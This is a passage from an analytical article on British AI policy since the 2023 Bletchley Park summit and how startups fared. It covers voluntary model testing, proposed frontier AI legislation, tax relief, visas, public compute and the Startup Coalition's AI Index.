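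## Whether startups lost by being outside the room

The founders feared that governments would make decisions at Bletchley Park that small companies would have to accept. Three years later, we can check whether that happened and whether startups got the support Hallas had asked for.

### What the summit agreed

The summit placed no legal duties on anyone and did not change what a startup could build or sell. All 28 countries that attended signed its declaration and agreed that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, to be produced before the next summit.

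Sunak's smaller meeting on the second day produced something more concrete. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the nine developers had agreed to work with the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. His reasons for involving governments were that companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and that competition discourages them from delaying a release. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but Clifford expected it to be under heavy commercial pressure to release its next model early.

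The agreement was voluntary. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute was responsible for the testing. The government formed it from its Frontier AI Taskforce, a panel of specialists led by the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. Sifted reported at the time that the institute had no power to make rules. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Marc Warner's remark that startups do not build models on this scale is still a good description of Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) said in October 2026 that the country had no general-purpose model developer of its own. The remark was less accurate elsewhere, since Mistral and xAI had joined the agreement.

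### Whether startups had to wait for new models

Testing could affect most startups only indirectly. Sifted warned that they might have to wait longer for the big developers' most advanced systems. If a developer holds back a model for eight weeks of testing, a company that wants to build a product on it starts eight weeks late. Its competitors start late too, which limits the damage.

Smith, in an opinion article for UnHerd, cites some evidence of delays. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames "regulatory friction", but the comparison is a poor guide to the effects of the summit. A developer that postpones a launch to finish safety tests would normally postpone it in the United States as well, so the delay would not appear in the 7%.

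The best-known restrictions of 2026 had other causes. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an undated essay in favour of regulation, describes two. Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release because of its hacking abilities, and chose which businesses could use it early to prepare their defences. Later the American government blocked non-Americans from using Fable, another Anthropic model, after its release. The AI Security Institute examined Mythos, but the British government had no formal say in either decision. A British startup that had built its product on Fable would have been in serious trouble even if it had attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

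### Frontier AI and British law

As of early December 2026, Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the country had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The AI Security Institute still depends on the cooperation of developers, who do not have to show it a model before release, report incidents to it or act when it disagrees with their own safety assessment.

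Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to change this by introducing binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", the same dividing line Clifford had used for the summit. Such a law would have covered almost no British startups.

In government, Labour has been reluctant to pass an AI law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued against making testing before release a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could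 pass’*). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has put more emphasis on an international agreement. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could do significant harm, and he has promised to push for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

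So far Britain has none of the licences or compulsory tests that critics in 2023 feared would favour large developers. Britain's dependence on a few companies seems instead to have discouraged regulation. Reynolds is wary of regulating the developers because Britain needs their models. Startups that build on those models may well agree with him, even if they would like developers to bear more liability.

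Some of the current proposals would affect more than frontier developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the British system. It wants, among other things, legal powers to examine models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt a release. These would mainly affect the biggest developers. But the committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would affect open-source models, and a legal duty on "AI developers" to prevent harm. Its summary does not limit that duty to the largest companies. The first gap is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, so a small developer cannot yet tell how much the duty would require of it.

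The other proposal, which the government tabled on 19 October 2026, is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and the government still has to consult industry and write the detailed regulations. A week earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, including from AI systems that escape human control.

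On Smith's much broader reading of the amendment, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests and punish companies that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company might count as a critical supplier. The law would then depend on who uses a model rather than how much it cost to train. A ten-person company that adapted an open model for an electricity network could be covered, while a much larger company making video games would not be. This is close to what the founders feared in 2023, though it has come through a cyber security law rather than anything agreed at the summit. The consultation matters more to small companies than the summit did, because it will deal with the actual duties.

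### What became of the Roadmap's requests

Startups did quite well on the requests in the AI Startup Roadmap, at least on paper. The quickest result came on 22 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Roadmap's launch, when the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced in the Autumn Statement that tax relief under the Enterprise Investment Scheme would continue for another ten years, until April 2035. His Labour successor, Rachel Reeves, doubled the amount a company could raise under the scheme. Since April 2026 the lifetime limit has been £24 million, or £40 million for knowledge-intensive companies.

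The Treasury had said in September 2022, a year before the Roadmap, that it saw the value of extending the scheme, and many investors' groups had also lobbied for the extension. The same Autumn Statement confirmed that the main research tax credits would merge from April 2024, at the 20% rate the Roadmap had proposed, but the government had been consulting on that merger since January 2023. The Startup Coalition may have helped to keep both decisions on track, but there is no evidence that it caused them.

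The visa took longer to change, and changed less. In November 2025 the government roughly doubled the number of foreign universities whose graduates can use the High Potential Individual visa, to about 100, and capped applications at 8,000 a year. The extra universities will help startups recruit, but the government did not adopt the Roadmap's idea of selecting people for their entrepreneurial potential. In early 2026 the Startup Coalition was still asking for visas with less "friction", according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s AI plan of action needs to shift into overdrive*.

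Policy on public compute was erratic. Hunt promised another £500 million for it in November 2023. The new Labour government dropped that money in August 2024, along with £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had never funded either. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A month later Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer with about 5,400 GPUs, opened as part of the AI Research Resource, the public facility the Roadmap had wanted startups to use.

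Startups got a dedicated share of that facility in 2026 through the government's Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI companies. Within three months, more than 200 applicants had requested over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply at most about 48 million GPU hours a year, so the requests amounted to well over a year of the entire machine's time. In June the fund doubled the compute on offer.

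Some applicants may have asked for more compute than they needed because it was free. Even so, the demand suggests that the founders were right in 2023 to call compute an obstacle. Some applicants were building frontier models, so British startups have not given up on the kind of work Warner thought was beyond them. But the scheme is only for companies that the fund supports.

The Roadmap's request for research on new kinds of chips may also have influenced government policy, which moved in the same direction. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Clifford chaired, began a £42 million programme to make AI hardware about 1,000 times cheaper to use. In November 2025 the government promised up to £100 million to buy AI hardware from British startups once the hardware met an agreed standard. Such a promise helps young chip companies because investors are more willing to fund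 development when there is already a customer. The state also spends little if the chips do not work.

The regulatory requests have had the weakest results. Founders wanted guidance on whether they could train models on copyrighted material, and they still have no clear answer. Narayan claimed in 2026 that copyright law made it "illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain. Breese reported that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work is unlikely to be committing a crime, but it risks a lawsuit from the owners, and one lawsuit could bankrupt a startup. The courts came closest to deciding the question in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, but Getty dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

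### The Action Plan and the AI Index

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford wrote for the Labour government, brought together many of these policies. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, launched it in January 2025. Its 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public compute by 2030 and "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to electricity.

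Fourteen months after keeping most startups out of the summit, Clifford gave the government the plan, which listed many ways to support their industry. This fits his explanation that the guest list reflected the subject of one meeting, not a preference for large companies.

For the plan's first anniversary, the Startup Coalition published an AI Index of the 1,000 British AI startups and scaleups that had raised the most private capital. Berchem reports in *The Startup Coalition’s new AI Index* that together they had raised £20.2 billion, were worth more than £45 billion and employed over 35,000 people. On average, each company had raised about £20 million and had about 35 employees. The largest group, with 388 companies, sold services to other businesses, while 129 companies were in health and 123 in financial services.

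The government had given these companies £456.5 million in grants, equal to 2.2% of the private total. Computer Weekly reported that the Startup Coalition saw this as a sign of private confidence but limited public commitment, and compared Britain unfavourably with France, where the state invests alongside private funds.

The comparison makes the government look less generous than it was. The grant figures leave out the tax relief behind many of the private investments, as well as research tax credits and free time on public computers. The coalition also chose the companies by how much private money they had raised, which makes private money look large. A list of young companies that had failed to find investors would be a better test of whether they needed more from the state. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, sponsored the Index and had an interest in one of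 its themes.

The coalition's new requests show what it thought was unfinished. It wanted a tiered cap on the shares universities take in their spinouts, and it wanted growing companies to pay no corporation tax on profits they reinvest. The average university share had already fallen from 25% a decade earlier to 16.1% in 2024. The coalition also wanted the government to open its AI Growth Labs, where companies could test products under relaxed rules, no later than 2026. The cap and the test sites closely resemble proposals in the 2023 Roadmap.

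Others questioned how fast the government was carrying out the plan. By January 2026 only one of the four growth zones announced had begun preparing the ground, and some data centres faced waits of eight to ten years for a grid connection, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). In July 2026 Burnham's new government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reported that peers asked what would happen to the funding and strategy.

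The Index also describes well the risk that most British startups run. Britain's strength is in applications, products that companies build on other people's models and chips, and this "operates at the pleasure of the lower layers", as Berchem quotes it. The restrictions on Mythos and Fable later in 2026 showed that this dependence was real. Even application companies that never train a large model therefore have a direct interest in how governments and frontier developers handle safety. In 2023 Clifford treated their distance from the frontier as a reason to leave them out of the summit.

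### Hallas after 2023

Hallas continued to run the Startup Coalition and to work with the people behind the summit. For its event on the Action Plan's anniversary, the group scheduled him to present the AI Index, give the closing remarks, and interview Clifford and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Narayan and a senior manager from CoreWeave were also on the programme.

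The choice of guests suggests that Hallas was still on good terms with Clifford and interested in the institute's work. It does not show whether he still thought the government had the right approach to AI safety, or whether he wanted a law on frontier models. The coalition's quoted comments on the Index came from his deputy, Vinous Ali, who said Britain was "already a leader in the application layer" and that the government should "double down" on it. The coalition was still asking for money, talent and compute, much as Hallas had in 2023, but that does not show whether his own views on regulation had changed.
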